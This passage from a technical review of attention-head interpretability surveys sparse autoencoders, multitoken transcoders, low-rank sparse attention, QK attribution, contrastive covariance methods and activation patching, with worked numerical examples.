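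They then listed the ten features with the largest share for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so about 90% of the heads seem to have at least two roles. They say "at least 90%" because ten similar features don't prove that a head has no other role. But the figure could also be too high, because a person reading the list may miss what the features have in common. Luger and colleagues studied a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions and also operates in sentiment classification and dialogue, with different features active in each. Their best guess is that the head has one broad role, copying whatever earlier content the model has marked as relevant. A list of features could make such a head look polysemantic, so the 90% is better read as a rough estimate than as a lower bound.

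Kissane and colleagues checked the result for one head without using an SAE. Head 2 in layer 10 had features for copying digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and for completing web addresses. On a test set for each task, removing this head raised the loss more than removing any other head in its layer.

The features also suggested that, of two induction heads in layer 5, head 1 needs a match of at least two tokens while head 5 needs only one. On random repeated tokens, head 1's average attention to the token that induction would predict rose from below 0.3 for a one-token match to above 0.7 for longer ones. Head 5's average was already 0.7 for a one-token match. The researchers then took longer matches from real text and replaced a token so that only one still matched. Head 1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5 kept an average of 0.43. Ordinary attention measurements thus confirmed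 a difference that the SAE had suggested and that a single induction score would miss. The researchers used features in the same way to clarify a positional signal in the circuit for indirect object identification.

### Why many features never activate

Large SAEs trained on attention outputs tend to have many dead features, which Wang and colleagues define as features that never activate in 10 million tokens. They trace much of the problem to the shape of the data. To measure how many dimensions a set of activations effectively fills, they take its singular values $\sigma_k$, divide each by their sum to get $p_k$, and compute

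$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10. The effective rank of attention outputs is about 60% of the available dimensions, versus about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, recovering 99% of the loss takes 39% of the dimensions for attention outputs and 95% for MLP outputs.

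A feature that starts in a random direction therefore points partly along dimensions in which the data barely vary, and may never become strong enough to be selected and trained. Wang and colleagues find the dimensions with the most variation and project the initial features onto them. Together with an optimizer designed for sparse updates, this reduced the share of dead features in a million-feature SAE from 87% to below 1%. Reconstruction also improved, but a feature that activates is not necessarily meaningful.

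The output matrix $W_O$ accounts for much of the low rank. Wang and colleagues suggest that heads in superposition write to overlapping subspaces, so the layer fills fewer dimensions than it would if the subspaces didn't overlap. They offer this as an intuition and don't test it.

### Multitoken transcoders

An output SAE describes what arrives at the destination, but its features have no counterpart at the source and aren't tied to a fixed combination of heads. *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues from April 2025, describes a multitoken transcoder, which learns the source, route and effect together. It predicts a layer's output from its input in three steps.

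1. An encoder computes the strength of each feature $k$ at each source position: $f_j^k = \text{ReLU}(e_k \cdot x_j + b_k)$.
2. The feature moves to other positions through a learned mixture of the real heads' attention patterns, $B_{ij}^k = \sum_h c_h^k A_{ij}^h$. The weights $c_h^k$ are the same for all texts and can be negative. The mixture also includes an artificial pattern in which every position attends only to itself, for computation that moves no information.
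3. A decoder writes the result at the destination: $\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \left(\sum_j B_{ij}^k f_j^k\right) d_k$.

Suppose one head gives 0.7 of its attention to the current token and 0.2 to the previous one, and another head does the reverse. A feature that mixes the two heads with weights of 1 and −1 gives 0.5 to the current token and −0.5 to the previous one, so it measures the difference between them. Jermyn and colleagues often found features that subtract the previous token, but they do not know what these features are for.

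Transcoders with 100,000 features were trained on an 18-layer model. Training penalized reconstruction error and active features, and another penalty on negative values before the ReLU prevented dead features. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising tokens, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features mainly used known induction heads, and many of these features had almost the same mixture weights.

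To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. Many behaviours therefore involve several heads. But if several heads simply did the same thing, a feature limited to one head would also need extra copies. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for layers that carry out more computations than they have heads, and the comparison doesn't show that this happens.

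Jermyn and colleagues tested whether what a head moves can be separated from where it moves it. They trained an SAE in the usual way and then learned which single head should carry each feature. These features were much harder to interpret than those of a one-head transcoder that learned features and head assignments together, and except at very low L0, the reconstruction was no better or substantially worse. This suggests that the QK and OV circuits specialize together, and that a dictionary should describe them jointly.

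To look for behaviours spread across layers, they trained SAEs on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10. One SAE for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. They take this as significant evidence for representations that span layers. But value vectors are computed from the residual stream, which can carry the same property from layer 4 to layer 10. Separate SAEs would then use two active features for that property where a joint SAE needs only one. This could halve the total even if the heads in the two layers do unrelated things with the property. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the layers read shared information than that they share a behaviour.

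### Low-rank sparse attention

A multitoken transcoder reuses the original attention patterns, so it can't explain how they arise. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried to replace an attention layer with a wider one made of many simple heads. Some of these heads were interpretable, but the team couldn't get the training to work well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which follows the same idea but simplifies only the OV side.

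Each Lorsa head reads one direction $w_v^h$ and writes one direction $w_o^h$. Its strength at position $i$ and the layer's output are

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, (w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

where only the $K$ strongest heads at each position contribute. The attention patterns are newly learned, and the training objective is to match the original layer's output.

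| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Distinct Lorsa QK circuits | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 |

The method recovers finer versions of known heads. One Lorsa head in Pythia performs induction only for "you", and two of the original heads share its work almost equally. About 25% of the learned units are spread over several heads. This figure suggests less sharing than the transcoder experiment might, but a unit can count as belonging to one head even if others contribute a little.

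In Llama, six Lorsa heads bring the operands of "36 + 62 =" to the last position, three for each number. For 36, one head responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

He and colleagues compared Lorsa heads with SAE features in 24 layer-by-layer tests, using a language model to score explanations. Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. So Lorsa adds a learned attention pattern without clearly reducing interpretability.

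Lorsa's QK side is less satisfactory. Performance dropped when the researchers reduced the dimension of the queries and keys, so they kept the original dimension and made groups of 64 or 128 heads share one QK circuit. Some groups have no obvious theme, so it is doubtful that their heads can be understood independently. Most Lorsa heads are also inactive, and early attempts to find Lorsa heads linked by query or key composition failed. By 2026 the team had combined Lorsa with transcoders for the MLP layers in Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the pairs of features that make each Lorsa unit attend where it does.

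### Describing features with rules

People usually interpret a feature by looking at texts that activate it strongly. Such examples can't show which words would have turned it off. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derive explicit conditions from the weights instead. They train an SAE on each head of GPT-2 small and use existing SAEs for the features $d_k$ that enter the layer. For an output feature with encoder vector $u$, they compute

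$$\text{value}(k) = u^{\top} W_V d_k, \qquad \text{match}(q,k) = d_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_k$$

If both are positive, an earlier token with feature $k$ and a current token with feature $q$ should activate the output feature. This is a skip-gram rule, the feature-level counterpart of a skip-trigram. In one first-layer example, the strongest rule is an earlier "If" followed by a current "then". The method takes the 100 input features with the highest value scores and pairs each with its 100 best-matching query features. It then ranks these 10,000 rules by their weights or by how much they affect the output on a small sample of text.

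About 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, though features in later layers need more rules and get worse results. The test is lenient because it leaves out weak activations, so the rules only have to separate the 100 texts that activate a feature most strongly from texts that don't activate it at all. It also assigns a precision of 1 to a set of rules that never predicts an activation. A list of 100 rules is not much easier to understand than a set of examples.

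The more interesting finding is that some features follow absence rules, in which a word suppresses a feature by drawing attention away from the token that would activate it. One feature responds to "com" after "://", but an earlier "twitter" weakens it. The four-string language with competing heads used the same mechanism, and here it appears in a trained language model. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect by adding one to four copies of the distracting word to the start of a text. Each copy lowered the average activation further. It is less clear how common these rules are, because the paper variously puts the share of features affected by distractors at over a quarter, over a third, and a majority. A few features also depend on counts. One, for example, tends to respond more strongly when "games" appears several times.

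The method assumes that the same feature attracts attention and supplies the content. A previous-token head breaks this assumption because it attends by position but copies content that depends on the token. The rules also cover only one feature per token at a time, and beyond the first layer, features have no exact translation into words.

### Units of the model or of the dictionary

The four methods differ mainly in how they treat attention patterns.

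| Method | Attention patterns | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | Taken from the model | What a layer writes, and which heads and tokens contributed | What feature was at the source, and why the heads attended there |
| Multitoken transcoder | Fixed mixture of the model's patterns for each feature | What moves, through which heads, and its effect | How the patterns arise |
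| Lorsa | Learned | The same, with a QK circuit for each unit | How far units that share a QK circuit are independent |
| Extracted rules | Approximated by pairs of features | Conditions that activate or suppress a feature | Effects that depend on several features at once |

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention scores in terms of features, which addresses the gap in the transcoders.

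None of the dictionaries reproduces its layer exactly. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the SAE recovers 76% of the loss, so nearly a quarter of the layer's benefit is missing from the features. When Kissane and colleagues intervene on a feature, they add the reconstruction error back, which keeps the rest of the activation intact but leaves the error unexplained. Comparing two methods may not reveal what is missing either, since their errors can overlap. He and colleagues found that Lorsa and SAEs make larger errors on the same tokens, and that these errors point in similar directions.

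A dictionary can also create divisions that the model does not have. An induction head can copy many tokens with one OV matrix, but a dictionary whose features each have one direction has to represent this with many features, such as "board" induction and "you" induction. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped features with similar mixture weights, the group sizes varied smoothly, with no separate classes of narrow and broad behaviours. So the number of features is weak evidence of how many mechanisms a layer has.

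Bushnaq and colleagues tested for this kind of splitting by changing the dictionary size. In transcoders trained on MLP layers, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. Their own method, which splits the weights instead of the activations, used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces whether they allowed half or four times the original number of pieces. This method requires the output to stay the same when any combination of unneeded pieces is removed or left in. If it split one mechanism into many narrow copies and marked only one as needed, leaving the others in would make the output too large.

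In the model's second attention layer, this method finds 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output pieces in use. Most of the query and key pieces have weight in several heads. This supports the idea of shared behaviours without relying on a dictionary of activations, but it is only indirect evidence that the heads share computation. The method also assumes that each piece of a weight matrix has rank one, and it has so far been applied only to small models.

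## Explaining why a head attends where it does

When Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it predicts "Sally". If we freeze the attention patterns and trace this prediction back, we get straight to the earlier "Sally". From this we can tell that some heads attended to "Sally" and copied it, but not why they attended there rather than to "visiting" or "sad". In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues called this the core remaining problem in their work on attention. Kamath and colleagues published a method for addressing it that July.

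### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The method, QK attribution, starts from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream of each layer. They write the vectors at the destination $i$ and the source $j$ as sums of active features, a bias and a reconstruction error:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a d_a + b + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_c g_c d_c + b + e_j$$

The attention score is a product of these two vectors with $W_{QK}$ in between, so we can multiply it out:

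$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \sum_{a,c} f_a g_c\, d_a^{\top} W_{QK} d_c + \sum_a f_a\, d_a^{\top} W_{QK} b + \sum_c g_c\, b^{\top} W_{QK} d_c + b^{\top} W_{QK} b + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{ij}$ collects every term that contains $e_i$ or $e_j$. The terms add up exactly to the score, and sorting them by size shows which pairs of features contribute most to it. Friedman and colleagues use the same product of two feature directions to rank their rules, but QK attribution also multiplies it by how strongly the two features are active in a given prompt.

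Haiku completes the prompt "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", shortened here, with "Sue". Suppose two features are active at the last "Mary" and two at "Sue", with their strengths in brackets. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the bias and error terms.

| Feature at the last "Mary" | "Token after Mary" at "Sue" (1) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
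| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 |

The total score is 9.5, and nearly all of it comes from two separate matches. If the head compared only one direction at the destination with one at the source, the rows would be proportional. Kamath and colleagues found both matches in Haiku, with only weak cross terms, so the heads must compare at least two pairs of directions. The bias at the destination also interacts with general name features at the source, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

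A large term doesn't always explain the attention weight, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Suppose that at the first "Mary", only the aunt-or-uncle feature is active, again with strength 2. That position's score is then 3, all from the match between aunt-or-uncle features. The same match adds 3 to the score for "Sue", almost a third of the total, but it doesn't favour "Sue" over the first "Mary". Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including negative ones, but they still have to search by hand for those that keep attention away from the other positions.

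### Which heads carry a connection

Before explaining a head's attention, one has to know which heads matter for the prediction. Take a source feature with strength $a_s$ and direction $v_s$ at position $p_s$, and a target feature one layer later with strength $a_t$ and direction $v_t$ at position $p_t$. Each head's contribution to the connection between them, which Kamath and colleagues call its head loading, is

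$$a_s a_t \left(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h} v_s\right) A^{h}_{p_t p_s}$$

A head has a large loading only if it attends to the source position and its OV circuit turns the source feature into something that resembles the target feature.

The formula works because only one attention layer separates the two features. With five layers of 12 heads each, a route could pass through any one of the 12 heads or bypass them at each layer, giving 13^5 = 371,293 routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth in routes by describing the residual stream with features at every layer. But they lose the linear treatment of MLP layers that transcoders offer, so an attribution through an MLP layer may hold only for inputs very similar to the one studied.

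### What the method found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier group of heads attends from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt" and writes a feature for "last token was Aunt". The attention scores of these earlier heads come mostly from first-name features at "Sally" matching features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the first "Aunt". This suggests that attention to the previous token can depend on content. But Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of this analysis, and previous-token heads are thought to rely most on position, so content may matter less than it appears to.

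To test the explanation, they steered the heads with high loadings by changing the strength of a feature only in the input to those heads' QK circuits. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads compensate by attending to it instead. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, steering fewer than half as many heads was enough.

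The second case is the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, which Haiku completes with "grand". A limited set of heads connects features for "small" to features for "large". Weakening the "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible". Weakening "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. So the instruction to give an opposite works at least partly by changing where these heads attend. The head loadings suggest that their OV circuits then help turn "small" into "large", but steering the QK side doesn't test that.

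In the third case, Haiku has to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The important heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. At the last position, this feature interacts with one that Luger and colleagues describe as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question". It also interacts with the bias, so the heads have some tendency to attend to correct answers in any context. Kamath and colleagues changed the model's answer by weakening the feature on option B and adding it to option A or C. However, they couldn't fully trace how the model recognizes 1945 as correct, because reconstruction errors hid the inputs from other tokens.

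The researchers had guessed much of this beforehand, but they were surprised by how Haiku answered whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another does so when they clash. "Banana" and "yellow" together raise the attention score in the first group and lower it in the second, while "banana" and "red" do the reverse. Haiku did not clearly work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with "yellow". Adding a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

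A convincing attribution on one prompt can still miss the rule a head follows. For the early Haiku head that connects the two tokens of a year, the attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending, which suggests the head treats all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

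### Finding the matching directions by contrast

QK attribution can name only features that are in the dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for the relevant directions in the queries and keys themselves. They choose a property, such as the category of a word, and collect keys that match each query in that property ($k^+$) and keys that don't ($k^-$), keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then compute

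$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\, k^{+\top}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\, k^{-\top}\right]$$

Suppose that queries and keys have two coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1, and that the first stands for the property. Matching keys have the same first coordinate as the query, and non-matching keys have the opposite one. In both groups, the second coordinates of query and key have an average product of 0.3, while the cross products average zero. Then

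$$\Delta C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{bmatrix} - \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The second coordinate cancels, and the result has rank one. In general, a singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives one set of directions for the queries and another for the keys. Lee and colleagues estimate the number of dimensions by counting how many singular values are needed for their squares to add up to 99% of the sum over all the squared singular values.

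The first test of the method used single heads trained to retrieve a label from one of 16 positions, based on two hidden properties of chosen dimensions. The method recovered both dimensions correctly as long as their sum was smaller than the head's dimension. Exchanging two keys' coordinates in both subspaces moved all the attention from one position to the other, while the same exchange in random subspaces moved much less. When the properties had too many dimensions for the head, the head packed them into shared directions and the method no longer separated them properly.

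Such interventions are necessary because a large singular value doesn't guarantee a large effect on attention. The average gap in $q \cdot k$ between matching and non-matching keys is the sum of the diagonal of $\Delta C$. A component $\sigma u v^{\top}$ adds $\sigma\,(u \cdot v)$ to that sum, so it adds nothing if $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, however large $\sigma$ is.

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, Lee and colleagues studied heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up a single dimension. Exchanging coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved some, but not all, of the attention to an item from another category. Doing the same in a random subspace moved far less.

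The researchers also used prompts that put nine objects in lettered boxes and then ask which box holds one of them, such as the jam. A head can find the right box by the object's place in the list or its identity. Place usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Changing either one moved part of the attention, and changing both moved most of it. This worked for objects that the researchers had not asked about when they estimated the subspace for place.

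The same subspaces can be used to split an attention score by projecting the query onto the subspace for place, then projecting what is left onto the one for identity. This gives a contribution from each property and a remainder. In one head, identity contributed more than place, though perhaps only because its subspace has more dimensions, and some of the score remained unexplained. Researchers also have to think of each property in advance, so the method cannot reveal what else the head responds to.

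### Tracing the signal back to its sender

A head's weights provide another set of directions without requiring a dictionary or a chosen property. The singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$ turns a score into a sum with one term per pair of directions:

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \sum_{k} (x_i \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied this to GPT-2 small on 256 indirect object identification prompts. They typically needed 20 or fewer of the 64 terms to account for a score, and often only two or three. However, their counting rule tends to give low counts, because it discards all the negative terms and as many of the smallest positive terms as the negative ones can cancel. For example, if the terms are 5, 4, 1, −1, −3 and −4, the score is 2, but the rule keeps only the 5.

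If only a few directions matter, one can ask which earlier components wrote to them. Franco and Crovella call this attention-causal communication (*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, 2025). They look for a small set of components and a small subspace such that the head would not have attended to a token if those components had not written to that subspace. They replace the softmax with a linear measure, the token's score minus the average score of all other tokens (*Why do attention heads attend where they do?*).

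This average can make a component look important when it hardly affects attention. Suppose three tokens have scores of 5, 4.9 and −10. The first is 7.55 above the average of the other two and gets 52.5% of the attention. If one component contributes the whole −10, removing it raises the third score to 0 and shrinks the difference to 2.55. But the first token still gets 52.3% of the attention, because nearly all the rest goes to the second token in both cases.

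Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, corrected this in a new version, ACC++. Each candidate signal is now what one earlier component writes in one singular direction. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero, this gives about 7,500 candidates. To rank them, ACC++ scales all the attention scores up from zero to their real values and adds up each candidate's effect on the way. For candidate $m$ and the chosen source $s$, the result is

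$$\text{credit}_m = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \int_0^1 p_s(t) \left( C_{ms} - \sum_j p_j(t)\, C_{mj} \right) dt$$

where $C_{mj}$ is the candidate's contribution to the score of source $j$ before division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, and $p(t)$ are the attention weights when the scores have reached a fraction $t$ of their real size. A candidate that raises every source's score equally gets no credit, because the bracket is zero.

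ACC++ then removes candidates in order of credit until the attention weight falls below a threshold of 1.5 to 2.5 times the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly. With 20 tokens and a factor of 2.5, the threshold is 0.125. The removed candidates are the signals, and repeating the search for each sending head builds a graph for the whole prompt. The table gives the average graph size for indirect object identification.

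| Model | Components, old version | Components, ACC++ | Connections, old version | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The smaller graphs still account for the attention weights, but only because the procedure keeps removing candidates until the weights fall. Removing some of the signals affected the model's performance on the task more than removing random signals did, even though the residual stream barely changed. This is better evidence that the signals matter.

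Franco and colleagues also had one language model describe each signal and another judge whether the description fitted 20 strong examples better than 20 random ones. The median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2 small, 0.65 for Pythia and 0.60 for Gemma, compared with 0.76 for features from sparse autoencoders in earlier work and 0.5 for guessing. Descriptions did significantly better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. Beating chance is a low standard, so the descriptions are more useful as hypotheses than as explanations.

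In GPT-2 small, the signals show that one head can attend to the correct name for different reasons. Head 9 in layer 9 helps copy that name to the output. If the name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to", the head responds to a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". If it comes first, the head responds to signals described in terms of more general cues about sentence structure. The graphs for GPT-2 fall into two groups by the order of the names, while those for Pythia depend more on the wording of the prompt.

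ACC++ can identify an MLP layer as the sender of a signal, but it doesn't trace what caused that layer to send it. The threshold is also chosen by rule of thumb, and a lower threshold produces larger graphs.

### How distance changes the scores

In models with rotary position encoding, the same two features can raise the attention score at one distance and lower it at another. For example, if a feature pair uses only two dimensions of a head and contributes 4 to the score at distance zero, and the model rotates these dimensions by 0.5 radians per token, the contribution at distance $\tau$ is $4\cos(0.5\tau)$. It is 3.5 at distance one, 0.3 at distance three and −4.0 at distance six. Real heads have many such pairs of dimensions, each rotating at its own speed.

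Bushnaq and colleagues include this effect by calculating how each pair of rank-one query and key pieces interacts at each distance. In their four-layer model, the query piece that helps produce attention to recent tokens also interacts with a key piece that is active on punctuation, line breaks and some common words. This second interaction is strongest at longer distances and helps most heads in the layer attend to earlier commas, full stops and line breaks. An explanation without distance would not distinguish the two behaviours.

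ACC++ moves the rotation from the weights into the input vectors. If $R_i$ is the rotation at position $i$ and $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_Q$, then

$$\tilde{x}_i = W_Q^{+} R_i W_Q\, x_i \quad \text{gives} \quad W_Q \tilde{x}_i = R_i W_Q x_i$$

The same step works for the keys, so one $W_{QK}$ and one set of singular vectors are enough for all distances. But a fixed direction in the transformed vectors corresponds to different directions in the original residual stream at different positions, which makes it harder to treat a signal as one property that means the same thing throughout the text.

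When the aim is to explain a change in attention, one can also measure the effect on the whole attention pattern after rotation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does this for heads whose scores change after researchers inject a concept into the model's activations. With $\Delta k$ and $\Delta q$ the changes in the rotated key and query, the score changes by

$$\frac{\Delta k \cdot q_{\text{new}} + k_{\text{old}} \cdot \Delta q}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

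Over the full context, removing the key term changed the attention distribution about three to seven times as much as removing the query term, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure includes competition between positions, but the key term contains the joint effect $\Delta k \cdot \Delta q$, so the comparison may favour it. The result shows only which side of the match mattered more, and finding the features responsible would still require one of the other decompositions.

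## Testing a head's role by changing its activations

A head can attend strongly to a word without the prediction depending on that word. Researchers test for this dependence by changing something inside the model and measuring the effect on the output. They can remove a head, replace its output with one from another prompt, or alter its weights, and each change tests something different.

### Attention weights as explanations

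Papers used to present the words with the largest attention weights as the reasons for a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice on models with one attention layer on top of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

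Neither expectation held reliably. The rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one negative review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the prediction unchanged. When the model encoded each word without its neighbours, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both data sets. This is probably because an LSTM's vector for "was" already contains information about nearby words such as "waste". After the first attention layer, a transformer's residual stream at one word also contains information about other words.

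Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these separately for each text, without checking that any trained model could produce them. That leaves a lot of freedom, as a calculation for a transformer head shows. If the weight on position $j$ changes by $\delta_j$, the head's output stays the same whenever

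$$\sum_j \delta_j = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0$$

If the value vectors have 64 dimensions, these are 65 equations. A head attending over 1,024 tokens then has at least 959 independent ways to shift its attention slightly without changing its output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole "adversarial" models to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. This worked to some extent, so they agreed that attention weights are not the only possible explanation of a prediction. They also used the different sets of weights to guide a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. The original weights also did much better than the adversarial ones on two of the other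 three data sets, and about equally well on the third. So learned attention does contain information about which words matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversarial training did not produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks, so whether different attention can give the same predictions may depend on the task.

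### What early pruning experiments showed

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) tested a trained translation model with 16 heads per layer by setting the output of one head at a time to zero. Only eight of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, made a statistically significant difference when removed, and for four of those eight, the translations improved. Most layers could work with a single head, but leaving only one head in the last layer connecting the decoder to the encoder lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by 13.56 points.

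However, when Michel and colleagues removed heads from across the whole model, starting with those estimated to be least important, quality fell sharply after about 20% were gone. In BERT, the sharp drop came after about 40%. A model can therefore need most of its heads even if it works without almost any single one.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed heads while letting the model adapt. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates. An English–Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU points with 38 of its 48 encoder heads removed. Heads that attended to neighbouring words or followed grammatical relations were among the last removed. Because the extra training allowed the remaining encoder heads to take over work from the others, the result shows how few heads the task requires but doesn't show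 how many the original model used. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that, in a theoretical model, about one head per hidden feature has to remain.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Setting a head's output to zero can break a model for reasons unrelated to the information the head carries. Suppose a head writes 4 or 6 along some direction, depending on the prompt, and later layers were trained with values near 5. Setting the output to zero removes the difference between prompts, but it also gives the later layers an input they never received in training.

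| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Whether the model needs the output at all, including its constant part |
| Mean | 5, the average over a data set | Whether the model needs the part that varies between prompts |
| Resample | 4 or 6, taken from another prompt | Whether the model needs what differs between the two prompts |

The mean keeps the constant part of the head's output, but it can also be a value the head never writes, like the 5 in this example. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) argues for resampling, citing the concern that zeros and means both take a model too far from activations that really occur. A resampled output is realistic by itself, though it may still be inconsistent with the rest of the current prompt.

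### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching uses resampling to make a controlled comparison. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The model runs first on a clean prompt, then on a corrupted prompt that changes the answer, and then on the corrupted prompt again with one activation replaced by its value from the clean run.

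Take "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the clean prompt. For the corrupted prompt, replace the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. In all three runs, measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 when one head's clean output replaces its corrupted one. Then the share of the behaviour restored is

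$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{3}{4} = 75\%$$

The shares for different heads can add up to more than 100%, so the other heads do not necessarily account for the remaining 25%. This can happen when the head reads what an earlier head wrote, because patching either one can restore much of the same difference. A head that works against the correct answer has a negative share.

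Denoising inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean one is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two can give very different results. In their invented example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron destroys the prediction. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace", so a researcher who only used denoising would miss the head.

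### Choosing the contrasting prompt

Patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt is about Angela Merkel and the other about Joe Biden, it can reveal where the model works out which country each leads. It will miss the components that determine that the answer should be a country, since they do the same thing in both runs. For "John and Mary … John", Heimersheim and Nanda list several alternatives:

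| Corrupted prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary … Mary | The identity and position of the correct name |
| Mary and John … John | The position of the correct name, but not its identity |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All components relevant to the task |

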